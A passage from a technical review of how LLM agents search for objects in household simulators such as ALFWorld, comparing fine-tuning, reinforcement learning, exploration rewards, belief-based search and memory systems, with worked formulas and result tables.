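An agent that overlooks the mug in cabinet 2 goes on to cabinet 3, just as it would if cabinet 2 were empty. Trajectory similarity uses only the "go to" commands, so both cases get the same score. Some of the train-like failures that Bae and colleagues counted may therefore be episodes in which the agent overlooked the object and kept going.

Wang and colleagues trained their ALFWorld agents on data from Song and colleagues, whose procedure Bae and colleagues also followed, so a rough comparison is possible. If 52.7% of the searches were train-like successes and 31.8% were train-like failures, which is the more likely reading, about a third of the train-like episodes would contain neglect at the rates Wang and colleagues found. If the figures are reversed, about half would. These estimates may be too high for the search itself, because neglect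 includes any ignored observation, even one that comes after the agent has found the object. Neglect also explains only why an agent doesn't stop when it should, not why it searches in a particular order.

Other failures don't involve an overlooked object. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent based on Claude Sonnet that had to heat an egg and put it in the garbagecan. The egg was already in the garbagecan, but the agent never looked there and ran out of actions. *HiPlan* (2025) describes ALFWorld agents that keep returning to places they have already checked. *ReAcTree* (2025) analyzes 39 failures by a prompted 72-billion-parameter model and attributes 13 to poor searching, such as incomplete searches and needless revisits, and only two to overlooked targets. The proportions may differ for fine-tuned agents, but the two kinds of failure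 need separate counts.

The yes-or-no probe could also help to study re-planning if it asks about a place the agent hasn't visited, such as whether the mug is on shelf 1. Asking about a searched cabinet is less useful, because an agent that writes "cabinet 8 is empty, so I will check cabinet 9" has noticed the result and would correctly answer that the mug is not in cabinet 8. Suppose shelf 1 and the first eight cabinets each start with a 5% probability of holding the mug. Once all eight cabinets turn out to be empty, the shelf's probability should rise to 0.05/0.60, or 8.3%. If the agent's answer doesn't move toward "yes" as the cabinets are ruled out, it isn't updating its belief. If the answer does move, but the agent still follows its old route after a clue has made the shelf the best choice, the problem is in how it chooses its next action.

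## Training methods meant to make agents explore

Better training could help an agent notice what it finds, or give it a reason to leave a route that isn't working. Researchers have trained agents on failed attempts, rewarded them for completing tasks or for exploring, and had them practice comparing observations with expectations. Most of these methods raised success rates in unseen rooms. But Bae and colleagues classified routes only for an agent trained on expert records, so the evidence that other training reduces route replay is indirect.

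### Learning from the agent's own actions

Supervised fine-tuning shows an agent only successful trajectories. Exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), which Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the agent's failures. A fine-tuned agent attempts each training task once, and Song and colleagues pair every failure with the expert's successful trajectory for the same task. Further training makes the successful trajectory more probable relative to the failed one. The loss for one pair is:

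loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here w is the successful trajectory and l is the failed one. π is the probability the agent gives to a whole trajectory, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the agent near its starting point. At first π and π₀ are equal, so the loss is 0.69. Doubling the probability of the successful trajectory and halving that of the failed one lowers the loss to 0.63.

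Suppose the agent opens fifteen cabinets and runs out of actions, while the expert found the mug on a shelf. This loss makes the long cabinet route less probable. But the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions, so any opening actions that the two trajectories share cancel out. If the agent finds a potato by the same route as the expert and then fails to heat it, the pair teaches it nothing about searching. (The cancellation is exact only if the agent's written reasoning also matches, since Song and colleagues count it as part of the action.)

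The failures also come from the same tasks the agent has just learned from the expert. A learned route usually leads to the object in those tasks, so training includes few of the failures that the route would cause in a rearranged home.

| Comparison | Seen, SFT | Seen, ETO | Unseen, SFT | Unseen, ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 60.0% | 68.6% | 67.2% | 72.4% |
| Listed by Bae and colleagues | 79.3% | 77.1% | 71.6% | 76.4% |

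In the newer comparison, ETO did slightly worse in seen rooms and better in unseen ones, as one might expect of an agent that relies less on familiar rooms. But the differences are only three seen tasks and about six unseen ones, so they could easily be due to chance.

Song and colleagues also tried adding the agent's own successes, but not its failures, to the expert data. The resulting agent scored 62.9% on seen tasks and 66.4% on unseen ones, hardly different from plain fine-tuning, so the failures seem to matter. After a second or third round of ETO, however, the ALFWorld agent scored below the fine-tuned agent it had started from. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because every round uses the same tasks and expert trajectories.

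*Agent Learning via Early Experience* trains an agent on the results of its own actions, without any reward. The agent tries actions that the expert didn't take, and the observations that follow become training data. In one version, the agent learns to predict these observations. In the other, called self-reflection, it compares its action with the expert's and learns from the difference.

This could fill an important gap in the records of an informed expert, which never opens an empty drawer. An agent that opens one during training at least learns what an empty drawer looks like, and by learning to predict what drawers contain, it learns where objects tend to be. Self-reflection is riskier because the expert in that paper probably knew where the objects were. A sensible look in the wrong drawer could therefore count as a mistake, and the agent might learn to avoid a good guess that happened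 to be wrong.

### Rewarding completed tasks

In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks and training strengthens the actions that led to success, whether or not an expert would have chosen them. Several of the household studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the agent attempts the same task several times and training compares the results:

advantage = (reward of this attempt − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

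Every action in an attempt gets the attempt's advantage. Training makes the action more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose the agent attempts a mug task eight times. Six times it searches the cabinets and fails, and twice it goes to the shelf and succeeds. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The shelf attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the cabinet attempts get −0.58, so the agent becomes less likely to follow the cabinet route in that situation.

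If all eight attempts follow the cabinet route and fail, their rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing. An agent that leaves its route in 5% of attempts will do so at least once in only 34% of groups of eight, and it must also find the mug for the rewards to differ. This kind of training can therefore correct a strong habit less often than a weak one.

Task rewards can also strengthen a fixed route. In a kitchen where the mug is in cabinet 9, an agent that opens the cabinets in order gets the same reward as one that goes straight there, provided it finishes in time, so the reward discourages a route only in homes where the route fails. If a training task starts with its objects in the same places every time, the best strategy is to remember those places.

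Early results in ALFWorld were poor. Song and colleagues trained their fine-tuned Llama-2 agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement-learning method, and its success rate fell to 22.1% on seen tasks and 29.1% on unseen ones. More recent results are much better. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to raise the success rate of a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 13.2% to 91.8%, and of the seven-billion-parameter version from 26.6% to 92.0%.

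Each test task allowed only 20 turns, enough to open at most ten closed receptacles. An agent that succeeds 92% of the time under this limit can't often be searching many empty cabinets before it finds the object. It could still be following short, familiar routes that usually lead to the object.

Xi and colleagues also trained separate copies on easy and hard tasks, sorted by how often the seven-billion-parameter model had solved them before training. The smaller model reached 85.1% after practising on easy ALFWorld tasks and 93.8% after hard ones. This fits the idea that an agent needs to fail in training to learn something better, although a task can also be hard for reasons unrelated to search, such as having to heat or cool the object.

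Good results in training rooms don't always carry over to new ones. Wang and colleagues compared GRPO and PPO with supervised fine-tuning for Qwen2.5-3B. GRPO raised success by 17.9 points on seen tasks and 20.1 on unseen ones. PPO raised it by 12.1 points on seen tasks but only 3.7 on unseen ones, which widened the gap between seen and unseen success from 15.0 to 23.4 points.

### From household tasks to other environments

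Reinforcement learning on household tasks seems to teach little general skill at searching, since such a skill should also help in other environments. Xi and colleagues found that training on ALFWorld raised average success in four other environments by only 4.9 points for the smaller model and 3.1 for the larger, compared with gains of 79 and 65 points in ALFWorld itself.

In one of those environments, SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search engine. Xi and colleagues describe a case in which a model trained on SearchQA and a model trained on ALFWorld both failed at first. The SearchQA model recovered by making its queries more specific, while the ALFWorld model kept sending nearly identical queries and giving the same answers until it failed the task. This only partly resembles route replay, because the model was repeating queries within a single episode, not a sequence it had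 learned in training.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training agents in ALFWorld usually made them worse in other environments. They started from two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one trained briefly with reinforcement learning in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and the other trained with supervised fine-tuning on trajectories from ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld. Neither version had been trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

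| Starting version | WebShop | Sokoban | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reinforcement learning in WebShop | 34.4% → 15.2% | 12.5% → 14.0% | Near zero |
| Supervised fine-tuning on three environments | 38.3% → 30.5% | 14.1% → 9.8% | 18.0% → 10.0% |

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Liu and colleagues' models had already practised in WebShop and could forget what they had learned, whereas Xi and colleagues started from ordinary Qwen models. The supervised fine-tuning seems to have protected skills it covered, such as shopping, and weakened others, such as Sokoban.

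However, an agent's success at shopping or puzzles is weak evidence of how well it will search a new kitchen, and an agent could lose its shopping skills and still search new kitchens well. Liu and colleagues distinguish new tasks in a familiar environment from entirely new environments, and note that much of the evidence that reinforcement learning generalises concerns the former. Route replay also occurs in a familiar environment in this sense, because the commands and types of receptacle stay the same in unseen homes.

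Liu and colleagues tried to make training more general by adding irrelevant details, such as the color of a wall or a monitor showing a shopping page, to the observations in half of the attempts. After household training, the first starting version had a success rate in WebShop of 23.8% with the added details and 15.2% without them, but its success rate in Sokoban was 11.2% with them and 14.0% without.

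Because the added details never affect what the agent should do, training rewards the agent for ignoring them. This could be the wrong lesson for household search, where a useful clue, such as cleaning supplies in a cabinet, can also seem irrelevant. If the added details sometimes revealed the object's location, the agent would have a reason to pay attention to them.

### Whether reinforcement learning generalises better

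*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) found that in V-IRL, a visual navigation environment, models trained with reinforcement learning coped with unfamiliar visual conditions, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning struggled. However, the models first needed supervised fine-tuning to produce output in a stable format.

*MEM1* (2025) found a larger difference in question answering. Both agents trained on tasks with two questions each, and the supervised agent also practised with one and three. The researchers then increased the number of questions per task:

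| Questions per task | Correct answers, reinforcement learning | Correct answers, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1.63 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 1.90 | 0.00 |

The supervised agent's performance collapsed on tasks longer than those it had trained on. This may be relevant to household search, because a failing search also lasts longer than most expert trajectories. But the reinforcement-learning agent also got worse on longer tasks. It answered about 35% of the questions correctly in tasks with two questions, but 12% in tasks with sixteen.

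Other researchers argue that the result of the comparison depends on the training data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning when the data is appropriate. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but adds that there must also be enough data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons used very different conditions. For example, some gave the supervised models no long chains of reasoning to learn from, and some trained them only briefly.

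For household search, the choice of training method probably matters less than whether the training data include situations in which keeping to the usual route is a mistake. Suppose an expert finds cleaning supplies and changes its route, going to the countertop instead of the drawer. Supervised fine-tuning on records of its searches would penalise a model that still went to the drawer. Reinforcement learning in kitchens where the old route always works would reward the model for following it.

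Reinforcement learning has a practical advantage here because the agent practises on histories it produced itself, including failed searches. This extra practice may be why GRPO did better than supervised fine-tuning in the comparison by Wang and colleagues. *Better than Your Teacher* gets some of the same benefit by having GPT-4o correct the agent's failed attempts.

Reinforcement learning also tends to leave a model closer to its original behavior, according to earlier work that *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* reviews. An agent trained this way might therefore keep more of its common sense about where mugs belong, but also any repetitive habits it already had, like those Bae and colleagues found in GPT-4o-mini.

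### Exploring before the task

Ye and colleagues rewarded exploration directly. In one out of six training attempts, the agent had no task and looked around, and they rewarded it for coverage, the share of checkpoints it reached. In the other five, it had an ordinary task and they rewarded it for success. They used GRPO for both kinds of attempt, comparing each attempt only with others of the same kind.

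At test time, an agent can also explore before it receives its task. It looks around for a limited number of steps, writes a summary of what it has found, and then reads the summary as part of its prompt while doing the task. Ye and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on the standard ALFWorld tasks with and without this phase:

| Training | Straight to the task | Exploration phase first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 28.7% |
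| Task rewards | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Exploration rewards | 49.7% | 54.4% |
| Both, five to one | 90.5% | 92.7% |

Most of the improvement over task rewards alone came from the training, which added 5.9 points even when the agent went straight to the task. The exploration phase added another 2.2. The five-to-one mix was the best of six that Ye and colleagues tried, so chance may have raised its score slightly. But mixes of three to one and ten to one also did better than task rewards alone, at 86.1% and 87.9%. When exploration attempts outnumbered tasks, success fell below 84.6%, probably because the agent had too little practice at finishing tasks.

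The 5.9-point gain may have little to do with where the agent looks. In failed episodes, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% to 24.9%, and the agent's error recovery rate rose from zero to 20.1%. An agent that stops sending the same invalid command will complete more tasks even if it searches in the same order.

The exploration phase alters the task more than it alters how the agent searches. In one example, the agent spent 49 steps exploring a bedroom with nine receptacles and reached 87% coverage. After that much exploration, it mostly needs to remember where the object was. Bae and colleagues allow only 30 actions for the whole episode, so their agent couldn't explore for that long. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that many real environments are too large to explore fully in advance.

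Ye and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen3-4B summaries written by different explorers, and summaries from only ten steps of exploration actually lowered its success. After free exploration of up to 100 steps, Qwen's own summaries lowered its success by 2.2 points, while Claude Opus 4.5's raised it by 6.3 points. Claude had discovered nearly everything, but Qwen still completed only about 37% of the tasks with Claude's notes. Either Qwen used the notes poorly or it had bigger problems than finding objects.

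The test with relocated objects is the closest to a direct test of route replay. On this and the other altered versions of ALFWorld, performance dropped less for the model trained on both rewards than for the one trained only on task rewards, and it dropped least when the model trained on both could explore first. This is encouraging, but an agent that has just explored the home may already know where the moved object is, so the result with the exploration phase doesn't show that the agent would search differently without one.

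Coverage rewards might also teach a new fixed route, since the score doesn't depend on the order of the search. A simple test would be to tell the agent in a summary that the mug is on shelf 1, in a kitchen similar to one where it learned to start with the cabinets. If it still opened the cabinets first, it would be following its old route despite the information.

### Predicting, checking and updating

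Wang and colleagues designed their method, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), to stop agents from ignoring what they have just observed. After each action, the agent writes three short texts before choosing the next one. In the estimate, it states what it expected to find. It then verifies this against the observation, and finally updates a description of its own position, what it is holding and what it knows about the objects that matter for the task:

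(estimate, verification, new belief, next action) ~ π(· | old belief, last action, observation)

In one example, an agent looking for a knife goes to coffee table 2. It writes that it expected to see whether a knife was there, confirms that the observation lists one, and adds the knife's location to its belief. The belief already states that the desk, shelf and side table have no knife.

The agent writes its estimate after seeing the observation, so the estimate isn't a true prediction, and the agent could adjust it to fit what it sees. A stricter version would have the agent write its estimate before the simulator replies.

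Wang and colleagues trained two small models with and without the loop, and success rose in every case:

| Model and training | Seen | Seen, with EVU | Unseen | Unseen, with EVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 37.1% | 41.4% | 20.1% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, PPO | 42.1% | 47.1% | 32.0% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO | 47.0% | 52.1% | 44.0% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT | 65.7% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
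| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | 77.8% | 79.3% | 54.4% | 58.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GRPO | 83.6% | 85.7% | 70.8% | 79.1% |

The average gain was 3.7 percentage points on seen tasks and 7.5 on unseen ones. The largest gain was on unseen tasks, where the success rate rose from 20.1% to 33.6%, or about 18 more tasks completed. Unseen tasks may have improved more because the agents relied less on memories of their training rooms, or only because the harder set left more room for improvement.

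The gains don't seem to come merely from writing more text. When Wang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek V3.2 to reflect several times, it completed 46.3% of the tasks, compared with 49.8% with EVU, which used fewer reasoning tokens. They also tested a version in which the agent only repeats the latest observation before describing the state. Simpler versions like this usually beat the plain agent, but EVU did better still. In the cases of neglect they had collected earlier, the yes-or-no probe now showed beliefs that leaned toward the truth.

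The evidence that agents search better is weaker. With EVU, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 18.2 turns per task, down from 20.4, while its "grounding rate" rose from 0.89 to 0.98. If this rate is the share of commands that the simulator accepts, invalid commands fell from about 2.2 to 0.4 per task, which accounts for most of the turns saved. Valid turns hardly changed, from about 18.2 to 17.8, so the typical search may be no shorter.

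EVU also doesn't remove two likely causes of a fixed route. The ALFWorld prompt still includes the agent's past actions, so a model can continue from cabinet 8 to cabinet 9 by following the numbers. The supervised version also appears to keep the expert's original actions, in which case it still trains the model to search in the expert's order. The written belief may not be enough to change the route, because it lists what the agent has ruled out but not how likely the mug is to be in each remaining place.

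## Choosing where to look from an explicit belief

Another way to get an agent off a fixed route is to choose the next place from an explicit belief about where the object is, rather than from the model's habits. Align While Search, by Bae and colleagues, does this without changing the model's weights. During the search, a separate module keeps probabilities for where the object might be, uses them to pick the next place, and passes that choice to the agent. Estimate-Verify-Update also uses an explicit belief, but the agent writes it down without probabilities, and the method involves extra training. Align While Search raised success rates in ALFWorld, though most of the gain seems to come from starting with a sensible order, and much less from changing it during the search.

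### One step of the search

The belief has two parts. The first is a set of written hypotheses about the household, such as "cabinets contain cups". A language model writes three of them at the start of the episode. The second part gives each type of place, such as cabinet, drawer or sink, a probability that the agent will find the object there. Each step of the search then goes as follows:

1. The module takes the three most probable places that the agent hasn't explored.
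2. For each one, the language model imagines what the agent might see there, such as a mug, a plate and a spoon.
3. The model revises the hypotheses as if the imagined observation were real, and the module adjusts the probabilities to match.
4. The module works out how much the uncertainty would fall on average for each place, and picks the place with the largest fall.
5. The agent goes to a randomly chosen receptacle of that type and looks inside.
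6. The module updates the hypotheses and probabilities again, this time from what the agent actually saw.

The uncertainty in step 4 is the entropy of the probabilities, and the expected fall is the information gain:

H(b) = −Σ b(ℓ) log b(ℓ)

IG(a) = average over imagined observations ô of [H(b) − H(b after a and ô)]

Here b(ℓ) is the probability of place ℓ, and a is the action of checking a place.

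The adjustment in step 3 has two versions. In the first, a language model reads each hypothesis and selects the places to boost and suppress. Boosting adds 1.0 to a place's score, suppressing halves it, and the module then rescales the scores so they add up to 1. The second version, which doesn't need a language model's judgment, raises a place's score according to how similar the observed objects are to the hypotheses, and adds 0.2 to the score for the type of place the agent has just checked.

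### A worked update

Suppose the agent is looking for a mug, and an imagined observation leads the model to boost the cabinet and suppress the sink:

| | Cabinet | Drawer | Sink | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| After boosting and suppressing | 1.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| After rescaling | 0.757 | 0.162 | 0.081 | 1.00 |

With natural logarithms, the entropy falls from 1.089 to 0.710, an information gain of 0.379. If three imagined observations for the cabinet gave gains of 0.38, 0.38 and 0.08, the expected information gain would be their average, 0.28. The agent would go to the cabinet unless the drawer or the sink had a higher expected gain.

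The calculation counts a sharper belief as a gain, whether or not the belief is right. If the mug is in the drawer, this update lowers the probability of the correct place from 0.30 to 0.162 but still counts as a gain of 0.379.

The boost is also very large. Since the probabilities add up to 1, boosting a single place gives it at least half of the total, even if it started near zero. If all three hypotheses boost the cabinet and suppress nothing, its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.70, then 0.85, then 0.925. A proper Bayesian update would depend on how much better the observation fits one location than another, but this boost is the same for strong and weak evidence.

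The belief was also too confident in practice. Across all 672 checks, it assigned the checked place an average probability of 0.34, but the agent found the object only 17% of the time. It still favored the right places, with an average probability of 0.45 where the object was present (117 checks) and 0.31 where it was absent (555 checks).

One likely reason is that the probabilities refer to types of place, while each check covers a single receptacle. Suppose the mug has a 60% chance of being in one of sixteen cabinets and a 20% chance of being on one of two shelves. Each cabinet then has a 3.75% chance of holding the mug, and each shelf has a 10% chance. The agent should start with a shelf, even though the cabinets together are three times as likely to hold the mug. Checking a shelf also doesn't require opening a door.

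The same problem affects the update after the agent finds a cabinet empty. The module multiplies the probability of the checked type by a fixed factor, but the right factor depends on the number of cabinets. If n cabinets are equally likely to hold the object, the right factor is (n − 1)/n, which is 0 for a single cabinet and 15/16 for sixteen. In the similarity version, the extra 0.2 raises the probability when it should fall. If the probabilities started at 0.40 for cabinets and 0.30 for each of two other types, this rule alone would raise the cabinet probability to 0.50.

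### When information gain changes the choice

In a simple search, information gain leads to the same choice as picking the most probable place. Suppose each place is a single receptacle, and looking there reveals only whether the object is present. If the place has probability p, the exact information gain is:

IG = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 0.5. In the worked example, it is 0.673 for the cabinet and 0.611 for the drawer or the sink.

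No other place can score higher on this measure than the most probable one, whose probability is p. If p is at most 0.5, every other place is at least as far below 0.5. If p is greater than 0.5, the other places have a combined probability of 1 − p, and even a place with all of it would only tie.

Information gain can therefore improve on the simpler rule only when the contents of one place are evidence about another. For example, finding cleaning supplies in a cabinet might make it more likely that the object is on the countertop. Otherwise, any difference between the two rules comes from errors in the imagined observations or the belief updates.

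### Results

With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Bae and colleagues report success rates of 87.5% on seen ALFWorld tasks and 85.3% on unseen ones. The unseen rate is 13.7 points higher than they list for fine-tuning alone. In VirtualHome, the method reached 69.6% on seen tasks and 65.2% on unseen ones, where it beat STeCa by only 1.6 points. Because the VirtualHome agent already has the object locations, its belief is about which program steps to use, so this result provides little evidence about search.

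They also combined the method with MPO, an earlier system that gives an agent a general plan for its task:

| Model, with MPO plans | Without belief search | Boosting and suppressing | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 81.3% | 88.8% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2% | 52.9% | 67.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.0% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.8% | 86.6% | 89.5% |

The similarity version did better every time, despite its odd treatment of places just checked. It raised the fine-tuned model's score by 10.4 points, or about 14 of the 134 unseen tasks. The gain was larger for the same model without fine-tuning, but that model still scored far lower, so the method doesn't replace training.

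A simpler approach can do as well with a strong model. ReflAct, a prompting method, has the agent describe its situation and its progress toward the goal before each action, without keeping probabilities. With GPT-4, it completed 93.3% of the tasks, and Align While Search completed 90.0%. With Llama-70B, however, Align While Search completed 76.0% and ReflAct 60.5%. Align While Search was weak on lamp tasks with both models. With GPT-4, it completed 12 of the 18, while ReflAct completed all of them.

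Better fine-tuning can also close the gap. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* reports that Qwen2.5-7B completed 94.1% of the unseen tasks after ordinary fine-tuning on successful runs of a scripted expert, which itself completed 89.6%. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different models and possibly different step limits, but it suggests that the fine-tuned agent in *Align While Search* was a fairly weak baseline.

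### Where the gain comes from

Bae and colleagues tested versions of their method with parts removed:

| How the agent picks the next place | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| At random among unexplored places | 74.6% | 19.8 |
| By the initial probabilities, never updated | 82.8% | 14.5 |
| By updated probabilities, most probable first | 82.4% | 11.7 |
| By tree search over updated beliefs, without information gain | 85.0% | 14.7 |
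| By expected information gain (full method) | 87.4% | 13.8 |

The full method scores 15.8 points above the 71.6% listed for the fine-tuned agent. Picking unexplored places at random adds 3.0 points, and the initial probabilities add 8.2. Updating those probabilities and using information gain together add the remaining 4.6. That last gain is about six tasks if the test used the 134 unseen tasks, so it could be due to chance.

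The agent therefore achieves more than two thirds of the gain without using what it finds to decide where to look next. The version with fixed probabilities searches in an order set at the start of the episode and stops when it sees the object. This is like following a fixed route, except that the order comes from general knowledge about homes and a description of the current room.

Not revisiting places may add more than 3.0 points, because the random version also discards whatever the fine-tuned agent had learned about likely places. Bae and colleagues didn't run a fairer control, which would let the fine-tuned agent keep its preferences and only stop it from returning to places it had checked. This restriction would help an agent that wanders back and forth, but not one that opens cabinets 1 to 15 in order, because that agent never goes back.

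Updating the probabilities didn't raise the success rate when the agent picked the most probable place, but it shortened the average episode by 2.8 steps. This is some evidence that the updates improve the search order.

The evidence for information gain is mixed. When the agent chose the place with the highest expected gain, it completed 85.3% of the unseen tasks, compared with 76.3% for the second-highest and 63.4% for the lowest. The ranking is clearly useful, but places with lower gain are usually also less probable, so the probabilities alone could explain the result.

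Another test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model without fine-tuning and varied the weight λ in this score:

score = (1 − λ) × alignment + λ × information gain

Alignment measures how well the imagined observation matches the real one. The agent completed the most tasks, 84.3%, with λ = 0, which gives information gain no weight. It completed between 79.8% and 81.3% with the other four settings.

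This does not establish that information gain is unnecessary. In the paper's pseudocode, the agent always chooses the place with the highest information gain, and the score only helps decide when to end the search. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, setting λ to 0 changed when the agent stopped but not where it looked. The stopping rule is also flawed, because a high enough score ends the search as "found" even if the object hasn't appeared.

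Varying the number of candidate places gives a clearer comparison. With one candidate, the agent has to choose the most probable unexplored place, so information gain can't affect its choice. It completed 77.6% of the tasks this way, compared with 81.3% with three candidates, a difference of about five tasks. With five candidates, success fell to 73.2%, apparently because the agent had more chances to pick a poor place.

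### Costs and limits

The method needs a model that can generate plausible observations. According to Bae and colleagues, smaller models such as Mistral-7B often can't, and their rankings hardly change during the search. With such a model, the agent again searches in a nearly fixed order.

A larger model doesn't guarantee good results either. With Qwen2.5-72B, Align While Search completed 32% of 50 tasks in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent has to reach an object such as a yellow box. ReAct, a standard prompt that alternates reasoning and actions, completed 52%, and LAC, which estimates the value of each action, completed 76%. Align While Search was first or tied for first with the other three models. The paper doesn't explain the poor result with Qwen.

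An ordinary agent needs one model call per step. Align While Search needs about four when it considers three candidates and imagines one observation for each, or about ten when it imagines three for each. In one test with Llama-70B, each step took 49,000 tokens and 103 seconds, so an average episode of 14 steps would take about 24 minutes. In a separate comparison on ten tasks, the similarity version took only 57,239 tokens and 134 seconds for a whole task. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the setups were very different. The method needed less computation than Reflexion, which has the agent retry failed tasks, but more than letting a fine-tuned agent act directly.

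Bae and colleagues also assume that objects stay where they are during the search, which is true in ALFWorld. In a real home, someone could put the mug in a cabinet the agent has already checked, and an agent that considers only unexplored places would never look there again.

### Whether belief search reduces route replay

Bae and colleagues applied their four-class test of repeated routes only to the fine-tuned agent, not to Align While Search, so they haven't shown directly that Align While Search reduces route replay. Its more varied actions and higher success rates are only indirect evidence that it does.

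Applying the same test to Align While Search would require controlling for route length. The method tends to find objects in fewer steps, so the share of train-like episodes could fall even if the agent still searched in the same order.

The belief could even lead the agent to repeat an old route in a new home. In the main ALFWorld test, the belief appears to come from the fine-tuned model. If that model learned from its training kitchens that mugs are in cabinets, it may write "cabinets contain cups" before the agent has looked anywhere. The real updates could correct this, but the large boosts may keep the cabinets ranked first for several steps.

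An explicit belief makes such a failure easier to diagnose. If the agent finds a clue and the written hypotheses don't change, the model has missed the clue. If the hypotheses change but their probabilities don't, the fault is in the probability adjustment.

### Memories of earlier searches

Stored experience can also help an agent without changing its weights. A memory system keeps records of earlier episodes, retrieves those that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt. A record of a search usually includes the route, so it could help the agent choose a better place to look, or it could lead the agent to repeat an old route, even if the model was never fine-tuned.

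Records can greatly raise success rates. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* gave unmodified models full trajectories from the scripted expert. With four trajectories in the prompt, Ministral 3-8B's success rate on unseen ALFWorld tasks rose from 4.5% to 64.2%. Retrieval raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 29.9% to 83.6%.

Much of the help from these records probably has little to do with where to look. On a group of harder task types, Ministral completed 62.8% of tasks when it had records of those same types, but only 7.1% when it had records of easier types. Every type of task begins with a search, so if the models had mainly learned to search from the records, the records of easier types should have helped more. The models seem to have learned mostly how to carry out each type of task.

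Memory can also do serious harm. Ding and colleagues tested several systems with two open models on the unseen ALFWorld tasks:

| Memory system | Qwen-2.5-14B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| Mem0 | 12.7% | 62.7% |
| A-Mem | 11.2% | 88.8% |
| G-Mem | 67.2% | 74.6% |
| MemCompiler | 82.2% | 91.5% |

A-Mem cut the smaller model's success rate by three quarters and raised the larger one's by 27.6 points, so the effect depends heavily on the model that reads the memory. The same study proposes MemCompiler, which uses a second model to track the state of the episode and pass on only the advice that applies at the current step. With the same memories all placed in the prompt at once, the smaller model completed 35.0% of the tasks, fewer than with no memory. Part of MemCompiler's advantage may come from training the second model on task success.

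These results don't show that the smaller model was replaying old routes. Ding and colleagues found that its attention to memories placed in the prompt at the start had fallen by 86.7% by step 29. An agent copying a long route from those memories would presumably need to keep attending to them. The decline fits better with their explanation that irrelevant text distracts the model and obscures the useful parts.

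Other agents do tend to copy what they retrieve. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied agents that query medical records, plan driving routes and detect network attacks. They found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, which they call experience-following. This spread errors when the agents stored all of their own results. The driving agent succeeded in 32.5% of cases when it stored everything, compared with 40.5% with a fixed memory and 50.9% when it stored only results that matched the correct answer.

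Storing only successful searches wouldn't solve the problem in household search, because a route that led straight to the mug in one kitchen may be wrong in the next. A system that retrieves the most similar kitchen is most likely to supply a wrong route when the new kitchen has the same layout but different object locations. Bae and colleagues looked for route replay in this situation.

### Storing lessons instead of routes

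In *MemHarness*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to check each memory against its current situation and then rewrite or reject it. Each memory is a short piece of advice, stored with the observation it came from. In unseen ALFWorld rooms, the agent completed 85.9% of the tasks with rewriting, 82.4% with unaltered advice and 83.0% without memory. On the main test, the figures were 85.2%, 79.6% and 83.0%.

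The differences in unseen rooms are small, and the comparison with the version without memory may not be valid. That version has identical scores on both tests for all six types of task, so Wu and colleagues may have run it only once.

They also tested the check directly by editing 1,000 situations, in ALFWorld and an online shopping environment, so that the retrieved memory no longer applied. In ALFWorld, the agent rejected the memory 6.4% of the time, up from 0.6% before the edit. It rewrote the memory in 56.3% of cases and passed it on unchanged in 37.3%. The agent was somewhat sensitive to the change, but it still passed on a lot of advice that no longer applied.

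A stronger model seems to handle this better. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6-Astra controls a simulated robot and rewrites a text memory after each training attempt. The memory contains lessons on doing the task, telling when it is complete and recovering from mistakes. It can also contain measured positions, but the instructions tell the model to treat these as evidence about one scene, not as commands to repeat in another.

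On 15 tasks with both familiar and new layouts, the robot succeeded 83.1% of the time in familiar layouts and 87.5% in new ones. Without this memory, the rates were 73.8% and 63.1%. Yao and colleagues also checked whether the robot was repeating stored positions, which tests for replay much more directly than a success rate does. In the median episode, only 11% of the positions it moved to were within a centimetre of a stored one.

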